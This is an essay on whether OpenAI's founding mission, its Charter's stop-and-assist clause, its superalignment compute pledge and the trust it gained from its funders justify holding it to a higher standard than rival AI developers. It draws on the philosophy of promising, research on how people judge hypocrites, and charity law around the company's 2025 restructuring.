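# OpenAI's promises and borrowed trust as reasons to judge it by a higher standard

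## What OpenAI pledged, and the question about its critics

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research group. Its founders said they wanted it to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, and over the next eight years it added pledges about safety. It also took money and a director from the main funder of research on the dangers of AI. Some critics think this history gave them reason to judge OpenAI more severely than developers that had promised less. Others think a company should answer for the danger it creates, whatever it has promised, and some worry that judging companies more severely when they make pledges will discourage them from making any.

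OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its 2018 statement of principles, the Charter, defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The usual methods rely on people to check what a system does, but the researchers Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever warned in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips called graphics processing units. These chips are expensive and every team wants more of them, so the share a team receives is a fair sign of how much its employer values the work.

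Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of their time. In 2026 the leading ones were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The safety community is a loose group of researchers, funders, forum writers and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Many of them have worked at OpenAI or have friends who did. The word "pledge" covers any public statement by a developer that it will do something. Not every pledge is a promise, and much of the argument about OpenAI is over which of its statements were promises.

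### OpenAI's history in outline

OpenAI opened on 11 December 2015 with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its donors had committed $1 billion, but it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years. In OpenAI's founding announcement (2015), Sutskever and Greg Brockman described a nonprofit whose research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and hoped AI would spread as broadly and evenly as possible. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted a copy of the announcement the same day for the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit. In that copy, the wording is "as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's own page today does not include "safely".

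Fifteen months later, Open Philanthropy (2017), the main funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance. OpenAI was still small, and its mission page from about that time listed 60 full-time staff. Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI (2018) then listed four directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky.

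OpenAI published its Charter the same year. It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and made the commitment that critics have quoted most often since, the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it.

By 2019 OpenAI had decided to grow much faster than it had planned, which meant spending billions of dollars on compute and staff. It therefore set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, under the control of the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment in the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees also signed agreements that OpenAI LP's obligation to the Charter came before their own returns.

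On 5 July 2023, about seven months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI announced its superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike. The team was to find, within four years, a way to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the same four years.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, by then chief executive. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and told him the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board. Sutskever and Leike both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team, which had about 25 members left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous ...*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said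 the team had never received anything close to the promised share. That July, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman and asked first whether OpenAI planned to honour the commitment. The company replied that it would, NDTV reported.

On 28 October 2025, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change, on conditions, after nearly a year of talks. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and replace the company's directors and held 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Every shareholder now owned ordinary stock, so returns were no longer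 capped. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the mission statement in the tax filing OpenAI released in November 2025 no longer mentioned safety.

OpenAI issued new principles on 26 April 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but he did not repeat the commitment to stop competing.

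### The four grounds

Critics who would hold OpenAI to a higher standard have drawn on four parts of this history. The first is its mission, as they argue that OpenAI owes the public more than an ordinary company does because it set itself up as a charity for the benefit of humanity. The second is the stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI publicly said it would stop competing under certain conditions. The third is Open Philanthropy's endorsement, since its grant and board seat led people to trust OpenAI who might otherwise not have. The fourth and most recent is the compute promise, in which OpenAI specified how much compute it would devote to the problem it called most dangerous.

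These are different kinds of things, and any that are binding are binding in different ways, though people often call them all "OpenAI's promises".

OpenAI's mission is a legal purpose. The directors of a charity have a duty to pursue its purpose, and a state attorney general can go to court if they do not, which is why California and Delaware had a say over the conversion in 2025. But the mission is so general that it is hard to name a decision that plainly fails to benefit humanity. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also profess to work for humanity's benefit, according to Lévesque's comparison of the three companies' language in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026).

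The stop-and-assist clause applies only once another project is close to AGI and is also value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. A critic who accuses OpenAI of breaking the clause must therefore argue that such a project existed. A critic who cannot show that may still have a complaint, for instance that OpenAI gave up the intention while keeping the credit for it, but that complaint needs different evidence.

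The endorsement came from Open Philanthropy, which decided to make the grant and described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with itself. OpenAI accepted the money and the director, but it made no promise to the public merely by accepting them. It did gain inherited trust, the trust people give an organisation because a funder, director or colleague they already trust has vouched for it, rather than because of its own record. It is much less clear that an organisation owes something in return for this trust than that it owes something when it makes a promise. If the trust was misplaced, some of the blame may belong to whoever vouched for the organisation.

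The compute promise is for 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, over four years ending in July 2027. These figures should make it the easiest of the four promises to check, but outsiders cannot see how OpenAI divides its compute, and one of Kahn's sources said that even the team never learned how the company meant to count the 20 percent.

### The question about the critics

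Suppose two frontier developers behave alike. They release equally capable models after equally careful tests, give the same share of their compute to safety research, and are equally open about what goes wrong. One is OpenAI, with the history described above. The other never made such a pledge, and no funder ever vouched for it. Does OpenAI's history justify judging it more harshly?

The comparison keeps conduct equal because, if OpenAI had tested its models less carefully than its rivals, critics could blame it for that without mentioning the Charter. The comparison also has to exclude size and influence, which would justify the same attention to any equally large and influential developer. Altman gave this kind of reason when he wrote that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", citing the importance of what the company is doing and not its promises. The senators gave both kinds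 of reason in one paragraph of their letter, beginning with OpenAI's position as a leading AI company and then listing its "fidelity to its public promises and mission" among the things the public must be able to trust.

When Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he said in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he was not endorsing the company's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge every AI developer, including OpenAI, by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This comes close to holding all developers to a single standard, based on the danger they pose and what they do, regardless of what they once promised.

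Whether two developers "behave alike" can depend on whether breaking a promise counts as behaviour. Suppose both give 5 percent of their compute to safety, but one had promised 20. Someone who counts the broken promise as behaviour can judge the two differently and still claim to apply one standard to everybody. "More harshly" is also ambiguous, since it can mean closer scrutiny, additional duties, or heavier blame for the same act.

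### Why the answer mattered in practice

Many people in the safety community based their decision about whether to work at OpenAI partly on trust. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of at least six other safety researchers who left in the months around the superalignment team's end, quit, saying he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". In mid-2024, members of the community pressed 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, to remove OpenAI's vacancies from its job board. It kept some, but only for information security and direct safety work. A job-seeker who thinks OpenAI's history matters has a reason to turn down a job there that they would find acceptable at a rival with the same practices.

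Funders faced a similar choice about what to lend their names to. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its 2017 grant to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the research the money would fund. Before any renewal, it planned to ask whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing risk. The answer would have been easy for a developer that showed no interest in safety, but Open Philanthropy would never have considered partnering with one. This is one way that organisations that say they care about safety come to get most of the scrutiny. By 2022, some forum writers were already complaining that OpenAI drew more criticism than less careful companies did.

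OpenAI's history also determined which tools campaigners and officials could use. In October 2026, a year after the conversion, the *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company against the terms it had accepted from California's attorney general. It found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on nonprofit control "but not the intent". Campaigners could hold OpenAI to those terms only because it had once been a charity and had needed the state's consent to change. The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection law against companies whatever their origins, and that month it served demands for safety documents on both OpenAI and Anthropic.

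## What a higher standard is, and what a promise adds to it

In December 2022 the question of whether critics were treating OpenAI fairly came up on LessWrong, a forum where much of the safety community argues. Rob Bensinger had posted *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, based on notes from Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AGI. Soares believed OpenAI was doing harm on balance, because its research brought AGI closer before anyone knew how to make it safe. But he believed the same of DeepMind, Google Brain and Meta's FAIR, so he felt "a little odd singling out OpenAI". He liked a lot of OpenAI's Charter, and thought the company took the danger about as seriously as DeepMind did, and perhaps a little less so than Anthropic.

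One commenter agreed and went further, writing that OpenAI got "an unfair amount of flak" compared with Google Brain, FAIR or start-ups such as Adept and Cohere. The commenter suggested three causes: OpenAI was at the cutting edge of research, its staff mixed socially with its critics, and it was "a heretic rather than an infidel" because it talked publicly about alignment while other companies ignored the subject.

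Another commenter was not sure any of this was unfair. The commenter thought OpenAI's place at the cutting edge was an obvious reason to pay it more attention. Because of the social ties, the community could criticise OpenAI more easily than anyone else could, and OpenAI might be getting a "warm fuzzy glow" from the association. The commenter compared this association to the one with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed a month earlier and whose founder had been a major donor to causes the community cared about. On alignment, the commenter argued that a company that described only the strengths of its safety work might do more harm than one that said nothing, since people would feel safer than they should.

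This reply included the factual claim that OpenAI made staff sign non-disparagement agreements, which prevented alignment researchers who had left from explaining why. Strong evidence for this came in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described an exit agreement she had seen, in a passage Simon Willison quoted on his blog. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed would violate it. Those who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had earned. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), the company had silenced hundreds of former employees with such agreements, and it released some of them after Piper's reporting. So in 2022 the silence of people who had left was poor evidence that all was well. That would have been a reason to scrutinise any company with such an agreement more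 closely, whatever its founders had promised.

### More scrutiny, additional duties and harsher blame

"Flak" can mean several things, and the two commenters did not always mean the same one. A critic may scrutinize OpenAI more closely, putting more effort into finding out what it does. A critic may think OpenAI has duties that its rivals don't. Or a critic may blame OpenAI more harshly than a rival for the same conduct.

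Closer scrutiny and extra requirements don't have to bring harsher penalties. A tax office can audit a large bank every year and a corner shop once a decade, and it can require the bank to file reports that it never asks of the shop. If both underpay, it can still fine them by the same rule. It would need a further reason to fine the bank more heavily for the same underpayment.

OpenAI's place at the cutting edge justifies more scrutiny but little else, since critics with limited time should focus on where the danger is greatest. Its closeness to the community also justifies scrutiny, though here the responsibility falls on the critics, who are well placed to look. The "warm fuzzy glow" may create additional duties. If OpenAI gained trust through its friends, it may owe them more candour about its safety work than a stranger would. The complaint about one-sided talk does support harsher blame,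 but for giving people a false sense of security, which a silent rival has not done.

The remark about heretics is instead a guess about why critics feel angrier with OpenAI than with Cohere, and it could be right whether or not OpenAI deserves the anger.

Unequal scrutiny also makes companies harder to compare, because critics who search one company more thoroughly will usually find more wrong with it. Soares noticed that the effect could also favour OpenAI, and worried that he heard more about its precautions than about DeepMind's merely because he spent more time in the San Francisco Bay Area. If critics have found more faults at OpenAI than at a rival, that is weak evidence that OpenAI behaves worse, unless somebody has looked equally hard at both.

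### What makes a promise binding

None of the reasons in that exchange depended on a promise. A promise creates a duty that did not exist before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this duty with the duty not to harm people, which everyone owes to everyone. People choose whether to make a promise, and they owe the resulting duty only to those they promised. Philosophers disagree about where the duty comes from. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, describes the main division as between those who trace it to the rules of a social practice and those who think that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

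T. M. Scanlon thinks the duty to keep a promise comes from the assurance the promise gives. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he stated this as Principle F, for fidelity. Suppose A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something unless B releases A. A knows that B wants to be sure of this, acts to make B sure, and has good reason to think it has worked. B knows all this about A, A intends B to know it, and each is aware of what the other knows. Then A must do what B expects, unless B releases A or A has some special justification.

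Breaking a promise can wrong someone who did nothing differently because of it. In Scanlon's example of the guilty secret, which Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) retells for students, a man gets an acquaintance to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have behaved the same way without the promise, but the acquaintance still wrongs him by telling the story. By the same reasoning, people who wanted assurance and received it from a safety pledge could have a complaint if the pledge was broken, even if they never took a job, gave money or shelved a law because of it.

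Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace object that Scanlon's reasoning is circular. B can be sure that A will keep a promise only if B has some reason to think so. If the reason is that the promise obliges A to keep it, the obligation has to exist before the assurance that is supposed to create it. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against this objection but argues that his view implies that some people can't make binding promises, when they clearly can.

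A notorious liar may be an example of this, since his word assures nobody. OpenAI's most sceptical critics present the same difficulty. If they never believed the Charter, OpenAI never assured them of anything, so under a strict reading of Principle F they could not complain on their own behalf if OpenAI broke it. This is hard to accept, because a promise to a suspicious person is still a promise.

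David Hume and John Rawls started from the social practice of promising. According to Liberman (2020), Hume thought we have reason to keep promises because breaking them is bad for us and our reputation for trustworthiness, while Rawls thought a promise-breaker free-rides on a valuable practice that other people maintain. On Rawls's account, people who were never promised anything can also have a complaint. If OpenAI breaks a public safety pledge, it makes every other developer's pledges less believable, so a developer that has kept its word can object.

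David Owens thinks people often want authority over what others do. He doubts that promising exists to give people information about what others will do, which he says most philosophers take for granted. Somebody who promises a friend a lift home tells her that a car will be there and also gives her the right to decide whether the drive happens, so a driver who would rather stay at the party has to ask her. Joseph Raz held the related view that a promise gives the promiser a reason to act and also a reason to disregard some of the considerations that would normally count against acting, such as the driver's wish to stay.

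These accounts all allow for a difference between a promise and a declared intention. A man who tells a friend that he plans to be at the library on Friday may change his mind. If he knows that she is counting on it, he should warn her. Scanlon's other principles cover expectations that people create without promising, and according to the Pomona notes, a warning can be enough under those principles. If he had promised, he would need her agreement to change his plan.

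A useful test of a developer's pledge is therefore whether the developer could drop it simply by giving notice. OpenAI would not break its word by openly abandoning its founders' hope of spreading AI evenly, although people who had planned around that hope would deserve a warning. The stop-and-assist clause uses the language of commitment and has a much better claim to be a promise. But the wording alone doesn't settle this, because companies also say "commit" when they mean "plan". Whether the clause is a promise also depends on who was listening, whether they wanted assurance, and whether OpenAI meant to give it.

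### A promise made to humanity

A promise to humanity is awkward because most people alive in 2018 had never heard of OpenAI, and people not yet born could not accept or refuse the promise.

On Scanlon's account, only people who wanted the Charter's assurance and got it can claim performance. They would include employees who joined OpenAI because of the Charter, donors and officials who read and believed it, and some other members of the public. Rawls's account extends the claim to everyone who helps sustain the practice of promising, which makes "humanity" a less strange answer to the question of who holds it. Owens's account fits a promise to humanity worst, because someone has to exercise the authority that a promise gives, and humanity has no office that could tell OpenAI to perform. Governments come closest, but none of them represents everyone.

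Release is harder still, because under Principle F each person can give up only their own claim. An employee who tells Altman that she no longer minds about the Charter has not released OpenAI from what it owes her colleagues or the public, and OpenAI could never collect everyone's consent. If its board could consent on humanity's behalf, the party that made the promise could also cancel it. Nobody else would then have gained any authority, and the promise would be only a solemnly declared intention. Anyone who agrees with Owens should therefore look for a narrower group that could hold OpenAI to its word, or treat the pledge as a vow.

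A trustee who manages money for small children may be a better comparison. The children cannot release the trustee from his duties, and he cannot release himself, so a court has to supervise him. OpenAI called its duty to humanity fiduciary, and fiduciaries of this kind owe duties to people who cannot give instructions. The comparison supports a duty of loyalty and care, but it would not make every sentence of the Charter a separate promise.

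OpenAI could also argue that its circumstances changed, since by 2019 it needed far more money than it had first planned for. Scanlon allows for a "special justification", but a rise in cost is a weak one, especially if the promiser could have seen it coming, because an assurance is worth little if it lapses as soon as it becomes expensive. A better excuse would be that the promise no longer served its purpose, as when a safety team already has more compute than it can use.

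In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), Rawls argued that the practice of promising allows various excuses for breaking a promise, but not simply that breaking it would be best on the whole. This matters for AI developers because nearly all of them believe the world will be better off if they succeed. If that belief were an excuse, no pledge to slow down or stop would bind them. Owens would expect the promiser to ask permission. If nobody can give it, a developer could at least announce the change before acting on it, explain the reasons, and leave time for the people who had relied on the promise to object.

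### Two laboratories that underfund safety

Laboratories A and B are the two developers from earlier that each give 5 percent of their compute to safety. Their models are equally dangerous, and dangerous enough that each laboratory should give 15 percent. Only A had made a promise, which was to give 20 percent.

A and B expose the public to the same unnecessary risk. Each falls 10 percentage points short of what the danger requires, and anyone who might get hurt can make the same complaint against both. A's promise does not make its models more dangerous than B's.

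But A has also broken its word. Suppose a researcher turned down a job elsewhere because A had promised her team that compute, and an official, reassured by the same promise, dropped a plan to require such spending. A has wronged both of them in a way that B has not. It owes them an explanation and, where possible, some repair, such as giving the team its compute late.

Changing the numbers helps to separate the two wrongs. If the danger had called for only 5 percent, B would have done nothing wrong, but A would still have broken its promise. If A had spent 15 percent and B had spent 5, A would have done everything that safety required, yet only A would have broken its word. Critics who judged A more harshly than B in that case would care more about promises than about the danger that made the promises worth having.

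In the original case, A deserves more blame in total than B, but the extra blame is for an act that B did not commit, so a single standard can account for the difference.

A's promise may also increase its blame for the shortfall itself, because the promise is evidence of what A knew. We usually blame people more for a risk they understood than for one they overlooked, and a laboratory that promises a fifth of its compute to a problem evidently thinks the problem is serious. Leike and Sutskever's warning about the limits of human supervision is similar evidence about OpenAI. But a company can reveal the same knowledge in a research paper or an interview without promising anything. If B's chief executive has said publicly that AI might kill everyone, B can't use ignorance as a reason to be judged less harshly.

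B's silence does not excuse it either. Promising is voluntary, so B broke no promise by making none. But it is imposing a risk on people who had no say, and they have good reason to want to know what precautions it will take. A man who stores explosives next to a school cannot answer the parents by saying he never promised to be careful. If companies that build dangerous technology owe the public some assurance, A gave that assurance and failed to honour it, and B never gave it.

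B's defenders could reply that its silence was at least honest, because it misled nobody and left everyone free to plan for the worst. That is a fair answer to a charge of deceit, but it does little for people who would bear the risk whatever they planned. B may also have kept quiet because it saw how critics treated A. If so, harsh judgement may discourage pledges.

### Blame and prediction

When A breaks its promise, its critics may conclude that it deserves blame for wronging someone, that its next promise is less reliable, or both. Blame depends on who A wronged and whether it had an excuse. Anyone who sees A break its promise can conclude that its next one is less reliable, including people A never promised anything.

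Some invented numbers show how the prediction works. Suppose that half of all laboratories are reliable and keep 90 percent of their pledges, while the other half are opportunistic and keep 30 percent. Somebody who knows nothing else about A should give it a 60 percent chance of keeping any particular pledge (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). If A then breaks one, the chance that it is reliable drops from 50 percent to 12.5 percent (0.1 ÷ 0.8), because reliable laboratories break 10 percent of their pledges and opportunistic ones break 70 percent. The chance that A will keep its next pledge drops to 37.5 percent (0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.3).

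B stays at 60 percent because it has never broken a pledge. This figure measures only how far to believe a pledge from B if it ever makes one, not how safe B's models are, and until B makes a pledge, nobody has one to rely on.

An excuse can affect blame and prediction differently. If a fire destroyed A's data centre, A would deserve no blame and observers would learn nothing about its character, because the fire would have stopped a reliable laboratory as surely as an opportunistic one. If A's revenue fell and it took compute from the safety team to serve paying customers, some people might excuse that, but everyone would know that A's safety pledges depend on its sales, and forgiving A would give nobody a reason to believe its next pledge. New leadership can have the opposite effect, because the company remains responsible for its past conduct while its record becomes a poorer guide to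 what the new leaders will do. This argument doesn't help OpenAI much, since Altman is still in charge.

Hume tied the two together in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, where he wrote that people who use the words of a promise accept the penalty of never being trusted again if they fail. One broken pledge rarely justifies a penalty that severe, and in the example above A still has better than a one in three chance of keeping its next pledge. The breach does justify more scrutiny, with observers checking where A's compute goes and putting less weight on what it announces. Harsher blame needs the other argument, that A wronged someone and had no good excuse.

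### Experiments on hypocrites and a study of car recalls

People tend to judge a misdeed more harshly when the offender has previously endorsed the value it violates, as vignette experiments have found since at least 2005. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) ran four studies to find out why. They suspected that people who condemn a misdeed give the impression that they don't commit it themselves, and that others dislike hypocrites for giving this impression falsely.

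Their first study showed that condemning bad behaviour makes a person seem morally good, and their second that it does so more convincingly than a direct claim to behave well. In the third, participants read about characters who downloaded music illegally. Participants thought less of a character who had condemned illegal downloading than of one who had falsely denied doing it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants considered them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet.

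If people react to developers the same way, laboratory A could escape much of the extra dislike by admitting early on that it was giving 5 percent rather than 20. But it would still have broken a promise, and the participants were not judging promises. A pledge is also more like a direct claim about oneself than a condemnation of others, and participants reacted more mildly to direct claims, even when they were lies. The participants were also judging fictional individuals, and it is not obvious that people feel the same about a company with thousands of staff, or that they should.

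Some of the closest evidence about companies comes from product recalls in the American car industry. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) found that carmakers with better reputations suffered more in the market when they recalled cars. This supports the prediction that a good reputation hurts a carmaker during a recall because its buyers had expected better, over the opposite prediction that it protects the carmaker because buyers are slow to change their minds. The finding stands out because most studies in the field look for the benefits of a good reputation (Rhee, 2009).

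This could have happened even if buyers blamed the respected carmakers no more than the others. A defect in a car known for its reliability is more surprising, so it gives buyers more reason to revise their opinion, while a carmaker with a poor reputation has less to lose. Even after the larger fall, the respected carmaker might still have the better reputation.

Carmakers also earn their reputations from cars that people have driven for years. OpenAI's early reputation for safety came more from its pledges and the people who vouched for it, because it had not yet built anything very dangerous. Most of its customers pay for useful models, so if the safety community came to think badly of OpenAI, the company might lose researchers and political goodwill but not many subscribers.

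## The nonprofit mission as a reason for stricter judgement

OpenAI has duties as a charity that do not depend on its reputation for safety. OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the top of the group, is a Delaware corporation. Its certificate of incorporation gives its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and rules out "the private gain of any person". That wording comes from a version the nonprofit filed in April 2020, a year after it set up its for-profit arm.

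### How a charitable purpose binds

A charity's directors have much less freedom to change its purpose than the directors of an ordinary company, who can switch from making shoes to making software if they think software will be more profitable. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case about a foundation, Delaware's Supreme Court held that those who control a charity "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". If they do something that plainly threatens the charity's purpose, they exceed the corporation's legal powers, even if none of them would gain from it. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of lawyers, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, relied on this case when it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring.

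Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, and the law requires a charity to use donations for the purpose for which it received them. A charity that raised money to fight malaria can't spend it on an opera house. Public Citizen, a consumer group, told California's attorney general that under state law OpenAI's assets would have to remain in charitable use even if the nonprofit dissolved itself or became a business. The Internal Revenue Service also exempts the nonprofit from tax on the understanding that it pursues a charitable purpose.

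Humanity can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, so attorneys general do so on the public's behalf. California requires nearly every charity that holds assets or does business there to register with its attorney general, as OpenAI (2017) did. Charity law therefore gives OpenAI's mission an enforcer, which a mere promise to humanity would lack, although an attorney general may decide not to act.

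A developer also can't drop a charitable purpose just by giving notice. OpenAI could announce new principles in 2026 without anyone's permission, but in 2025 it could not safely convert its business until two attorneys general had agreed not to object.

### The loss of "safely" from the tax filings

Every year OpenAI's nonprofit describes its mission in a public tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording from 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. It dropped the sentence about sharing in 2018. By 2021 it no longer mentioned helping the world and planned to develop and deploy safe AI itself. In 2022 it added the word "safely", making its mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity".

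OpenAI's tax return for 2024 reduced its mission statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It didn't mention safety, and it dropped the phrase about being unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier filing had included the word "safely". According to Willison's record, only the returns for 2022 and 2023 used that word, though all the earlier ones mentioned "safe" AI.

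This is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it looks. A tax return describes a charity's purpose but does not set it, so the filing did not change the directors' legal duty. The new sentence also nearly repeats the purpose already in the certificate, and it would be hard to argue that an AGI that escaped human control had benefited all of humanity. Still, OpenAI chose to remove its most specific description of how it would pursue the mission just as it was giving investors a larger claim on its profits, and a critic can reasonably ask why.

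### From a public purpose to a higher standard

OpenAI took money, staff and legal privileges for a public purpose. The argument for judging it more strictly is that an organisation that does this owes the public more than an ordinary company does, and that OpenAI therefore acts worse than an ordinary company when both do the same thing for commercial reasons.

Not For Private Gain made a version of this argument in its April 2025 letter, which ten former OpenAI employees signed along with the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They accepted that a commercial company might build AGI responsibly, but they wrote in a footnote that OpenAI had "committed to holding itself to a higher standard in its Articles of Incorporation" and in public statements. They thought that OpenAI, having repeatedly benefited from being a charity, should not be able to discard that structure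 under the pressure it was meant to resist.

OpenAI can hardly deny that it benefited from its nonprofit mission. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, quoted former employees who had called its structure "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". OpenAI used the quotation to show how much care it had taken in 2019, but the quotation also supports the critics, since some recruits might not have joined an ordinary company.

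The donations are a less straightforward benefit. They were small compared with the billions that investors later put in, though they paid for research before OpenAI had much to sell. The New York Times reported in December 2026 that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). That is more than a thousand times what donors gave, so if OpenAI owed them only a good return for charity, it has done more than it owed.

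Not For Private Gain rejected this way of measuring the debt, because donors had given for one purpose and not for charity in general. It imagined a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project to a business in 1943 to fund other good works. The comparison fits OpenAI's first restructuring plan well, because the nonprofit would have lost control of the company and spent its money on health care, education and science.

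A charity does owe the public more by law, but the extra duty is mostly about why its directors act. Suppose a charitable hospital and a commercial clinic both close an emergency ward that loses money. People living nearby lose a ward in either case, but the clinic's owners can justify the decision by pointing to the losses, while the hospital's directors need to show that closing the ward lets them treat patients better elsewhere.

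So the same commercial conduct is not always worse when OpenAI does it. Selling subscriptions or signing a large contract with Microsoft can serve the mission, and when it does, OpenAI is no more at fault than a rival would be. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each release a model before finishing its safety tests because a competitor is about to launch. Both expose the public to the same risk and deserve the same blame for it. If OpenAI's nonprofit directors allowed the early release for the sake of investors' returns, they also broke a duty to the public that the rival's directors may not have. As with the laboratory that broke its compute promise, the extra blame is for a separate wrong. The mission is therefore a much better reason to hold OpenAI to additional duties, and to examine how it makes decisions more closely, than to blame it more heavily for the same risk.

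### OpenAI's case that the mission needs capital

OpenAI told California's attorney general that donations could never have paid for its mission. It said that training GPT-3 in 2020 took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. By 2025 it was competing with Meta, which planned up to $65 billion in capital spending that year, and Google, which planned $75 billion. Many investors had declined to invest without ordinary shares. OpenAI argued that it would lose its ability to make AGI beneficial if companies with no charitable duty overtook it.

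This explains the for-profit arm of 2019 fairly well, but it explains much less well why the nonprofit should give up control, as OpenAI proposed in December 2024. Altman had told the U.S. Senate in May 2023 that the company's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused" on its mission, and had named nonprofit control and the profit caps among its safeguards. OpenAI did need more money by the end of 2024. But its founders had made it a charity because they expected money to pull AI companies away from the public interest, so greater financial pressure was hardly a reason to end nonprofit control.

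Later events also count against the claim that nonprofit control had to end. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. Two months after the restructuring closed, SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, according to the Fletcher School at Tufts University. Investors were evidently willing to accept some nonprofit control, though they may not have accepted profit caps, which OpenAI removed in both versions of the plan.

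OpenAI's argument also assumes that humanity is better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before its rivals. Not For Private Gain questioned this, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests and lobbied privately against regulation it supported in public. It added that OpenAI's legal duty to humanity was what most distinguished it from its rivals, and that the company was proposing to weaken that duty to keep up with them. The argument would also leave OpenAI's directors as free as those of any other company, because if staying ahead always serves the mission, the mission permits anything that helps OpenAI stay ahead.

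OpenAI's other reply is that its mission allows it to build AGI itself, and this is correct. In the Charter, OpenAI said it would try to build AGI directly and argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to have enough influence. Critics who think OpenAI betrayed its charity simply by building and selling powerful AI are therefore wrong. But the mission doesn't require OpenAI to build AGI first. The Charter says OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others succeed. In a 2019 interview, Brockman said, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." He said the goal was for AGI to go well for the world.

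### The board dispute and Musk's lawsuit

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its strongest power over the company and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the employees backed Altman, and Reuters reported that investors were considering suing the board.

People who distrust OpenAI often treat Altman's quick return as the moment profit defeated the mission. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations argued in a petition to California's attorney general that employees had backed Altman because of their financial stakes in the company. OpenAI called that an "outrageous claim" without any support. Employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed, but many had also worked with Altman for years and believed in what they were building, and the petition doesn't show how much each motive mattered. The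 law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not a disagreement over product safety.

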